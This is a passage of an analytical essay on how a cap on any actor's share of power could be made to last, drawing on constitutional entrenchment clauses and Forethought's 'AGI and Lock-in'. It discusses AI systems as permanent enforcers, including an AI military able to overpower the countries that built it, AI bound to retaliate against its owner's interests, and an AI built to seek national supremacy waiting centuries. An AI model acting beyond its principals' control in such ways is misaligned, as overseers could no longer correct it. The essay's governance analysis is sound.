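Courts sometimes enforce entrenchment clauses, which restrict changes to a constitution. Hein, in *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy*, examined 114 decisions by Europe's highest courts between 1945 and 2016 and found 28 that struck down an amendment for violating such a clause. He judges that only about a third of the 28 protected essentials such as democracy or human rights, and that most restricted democratic self-rule illegitimately. His count leaves out amendments that these clauses deterred people from proposing, so it may understate the clauses' benefits.

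### How long would it last?

If a cap has the same chance r of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

The estimated risk has to include every way the cap could fail. If a breakout, a conspiracy, a captured court, a hidden stock of chips and an obsolete measure each had a 0.1% chance per year of ending the cap, the total risk would be about 0.5% per year. The cap would then have a 61% chance of lasting a century.

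Nobody could show from experience that the yearly risk was as low as 0.01%. The oldest unamendable clause still in force is Norway's, which has protected the spirit of its constitution since 1814. A clause with a 1.4% yearly risk of failing would have a 5% chance of lasting that long, so Norway's record is consistent with a risk of either 1% or 0.01%. Norway's clause is also the longest survivor among many, most of which did worse.

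But the risk doesn't have to be tiny from the start if it keeps falling. If a cap's yearly risk of collapse started at 1% and halved every ten years, the cap would have an 86% chance of never collapsing. If the risk halved only every 50 years, the chance would be 48%. The outlook is much worse if inspections become less reliable over time, because the risk would then rise.

### How AI could make rules last

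Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed goal for millions of years. They attribute the end of earlier regimes to foreign invasion, the death of leaders, new technologies that changed people's values, and rebellion, often by the regime's own soldiers. AI could remove most of these causes.

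The institution could first preserve the goal in much more detail than writing can. A treaty doesn't settle questions its drafters never considered, but an AI system that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with them could still apply their intentions centuries later. The institution would keep exact copies of the system at many sites, use error correction to repair damaged data, and could have several copies vote on each case. If each of five copies had an independent 1% chance of misjudging a case, the chance of a wrong majority would be about one in 100,000.

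Exact copying doesn't stop an AI system's goals from changing as it learns about the world. To prevent that, the institution could regularly reset its systems to a tested state. For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original, describe the situation to each in a different way and compare their answers. If an argument repeatedly disrupted their judgement, the institution could keep its systems away from that argument, or even halt technological progress.

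AI guards would also enforce the rule without growing old, tired or disloyal. The institution could assign one to watch each person on Earth, though the three researchers think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

They describe what is feasible, not what is likely, and admit that they can't rule out every source of drift. They also assume that somebody has learned to build AI systems that reliably pursue the intended goal. More importantly for a share cap, their argument for million-year stability requires the institution to have uncontested military and economic dominance, which is what a cap exists to prevent.

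### Could three rivals do the same?

A dominant institution can rely on slow, heavily checked AI because it can stop anyone else from building something faster. It can also ban research that might unsettle its systems. An actor with a third of the power would fall behind if it alone did either, so all the major actors would have to accept the same restraints, which would be a much broader agreement than a cap.

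The rivals could instead build one enforcer together. Forethought imagines the United States and China jointly designing an impartial military, run by AI systems bound to uphold their deal. In principle, both countries could check the motives of these systems more thoroughly than those of human officers. But this would be another central enforcer strong enough to overpower the countries that built it, and if its goals were permanent, nobody could correct a mistake in them.

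Alternatively, each actor could bind its own AI to the deal. Forethought suggests systems that would retaliate in proportion to any breach, even when retaliation no longer served their owner's interests, and others that would damage their own country's assets if its government broke the deal. Rivals would find it hard to verify that these systems would act as promised. A government that can retrain its system can also delete the commitment, so a permanent commitment would require it to hand part of its forces to a machine it no longer controls.

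Having several actors offers some protection if they can correct one another. Suppose there are three, and each has a 0.01% chance a year of turning against the cap. If any one of them can destroy it, the cap has a 74% chance of lasting a thousand years. Suppose instead that each has a 1% chance, but the other two can always make a lone defector comply again within the year, so the cap fails only if at least two defect in the same year. The cap again has a 74% chance of lasting a thousand years. Mutual enforcement, if it worked, would therefore allow each actor to be a hundred times more likely to defect without shortening the cap's expected life.

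This assumes that defections are independent, but three actors running similar AI systems might all be vulnerable to the same flaw or persuasive argument. Faithful copying would preserve ambitions as well as promises. Human rivalries sometimes fade when leaders die, but an AI system built to seek its country's supremacy could wait centuries for an opportunity.

### One lapse or one lasting mistake

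The case for permanence is that someone could win for good during a brief lapse. If a cap lapsed for a year every three decades, and each lapse carried a 5% chance that somebody would gain an unbeatable lead, the chance of this happening within 300 years would be 40%. Even before a lapse, Forethought warns, parties who know a deal will soon expire may race to improve their bargaining positions, and the deal may unravel early.

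The case for revision is that the first drafters will probably get important things wrong. They might choose a measure, such as H100-equivalents, that later tracks power poorly. They might write rules for states and companies that leave out some new kind of actor, such as a group of AI systems with no owner. Responding to a plague might require more computing than any one actor was allowed to have.

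Permanent caps might also preserve an unjust starting point. The American constitution forbids depriving any state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. This is one of the most durable limits on shares of power, and it has kept large states from taking votes from small ones. But the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest in 1790 and nearly 70 times as many in 2020, and each state still has two votes. A cap could go wrong similarly if three powers began with a third each, because a newcomer could then gain power only if one of them gave some up.

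Unamendable rules can also restrict argument. *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* describes how such rules conflict with the democratic expectation that people can revise their laws. The conflict has been sharp in Turkey, where the constitution forbids amending its commitments to secularism and territorial unity. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (2024) cites a count of 27 Turkish party bans between 1961 and 2019, against Kurdish parties and parties that judges considered Islamist. Defenders of a cap could similarly treat anyone who wanted a different limit as an enemy of the whole arrangement.

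In 2017, Germany's constitutional court said that it would not ban a party merely for opposing federalism or the republic, although the constitution forbids amending either, because a country can be a free democracy without them. Drafters of a cap could make the same distinction. The principle that no actor may become able to overpower all the others deserves very strong protection. The cap's number, its measure and the list of actors it covers are only means to that end, and people should be able to change them.

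### Changing the number without losing the cap

Every procedure for changing the number also gives someone a way to get rid of the cap.

| Design | How someone could use it to remove the cap | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reviews | Raise the limit a little each time, or refuse to renew it | A maximum that reviews can't exceed, with the old limit continuing if talks fail |
| Supermajority votes | Buy or threaten enough voters | Consent of the weakest actors to any increase |
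| Automatic adjustment | Falsify or redefine the figures in the formula | Several independent counts |
| Emergency exceptions | Invent an emergency, or never end one | A short time limit, and a right for others to end it |
| Voiding by an AI judge | Influence the judge | Several judges, with the cap in force until a replacement is ready |

Reviews can make an agreement possible. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, and Forethought thinks this helped because nobody yet knew what the continent's resources were worth. But small changes made at each review can add up. If reviewers raised a one-third limit by a tenth of its value every 20 years, one actor could lawfully hold more than half of the total after a century. A fixed maximum of 40% would stop this at the second review.

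To avoid a race as the cap nears expiry, the parties could meet every ten years to extend it to 30 years from the date of the meeting. If they refused to extend it, it would still have 20 years to run. This would also let them begin with a limited commitment and lengthen it as they learned which safeguards worked, much as *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that institutions will gradually become more stable. But they might be bound by a bad rule for 20 years, which could be a very long time if AI is advancing quickly.

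Voting rules are hard to set when there are few actors. With three equal powers, a two-thirds rule would let any two abolish the cap and divide up the third, while a unanimity rule would let one block a repair that the other two knew was necessary. Maryland's 1776 constitution, its first, offers a partial solution. Delegates from the Eastern Shore secured a rule requiring two thirds of each chamber to change their region's special arrangements, which in practice gave them a veto. Raising a cap could require the consent of most of the weakest actors, though a rich actor might still buy that consent.

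A formula would avoid votes, but a leader could raise its own limit by influencing how its rivals are counted. Drafters could set the limit at the share above which a leader could defeat its rivals one at a time. By Lanchester's square law, that share is 1/(1 + √n) for n equal rivals. A leader with nine rivals would then have a limit of a quarter, but if it persuaded whoever counts the rivals to treat them as four blocs, its limit would rise to a third.

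Forethought also suggests letting an agreed future AI model void a deal if it finds that the parties misjudged the terms, given what they could have known at the time. This could free people from a foolish deal. But an actor that secretly controlled the model could end a cap with a single ruling, so for caps the model should at most be able to order a renegotiation.

Germany's Basic Law is a useful guide to handling emergencies. In a legislative emergency, the government can pass bills that the lower chamber has rejected, if the upper chamber agrees. It can do this for only six months during a chancellor's term, and it can't use these laws to amend or suspend the constitution. If the federal government takes command of a state's police in a crisis, the upper chamber can cancel the order at any time.

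Time limits work less well for chips, because an actor would still have the chips it bought under an emergency law after the law lapsed. An actor whose share had grown from a third to 45% during a plague would have to transfer about a quarter of its chips to others to get back under the cap, and by then it might be strong enough to refuse. It would be safer for other actors to lend it computing capacity in their own data centres, which they could switch off when the emergency ended.
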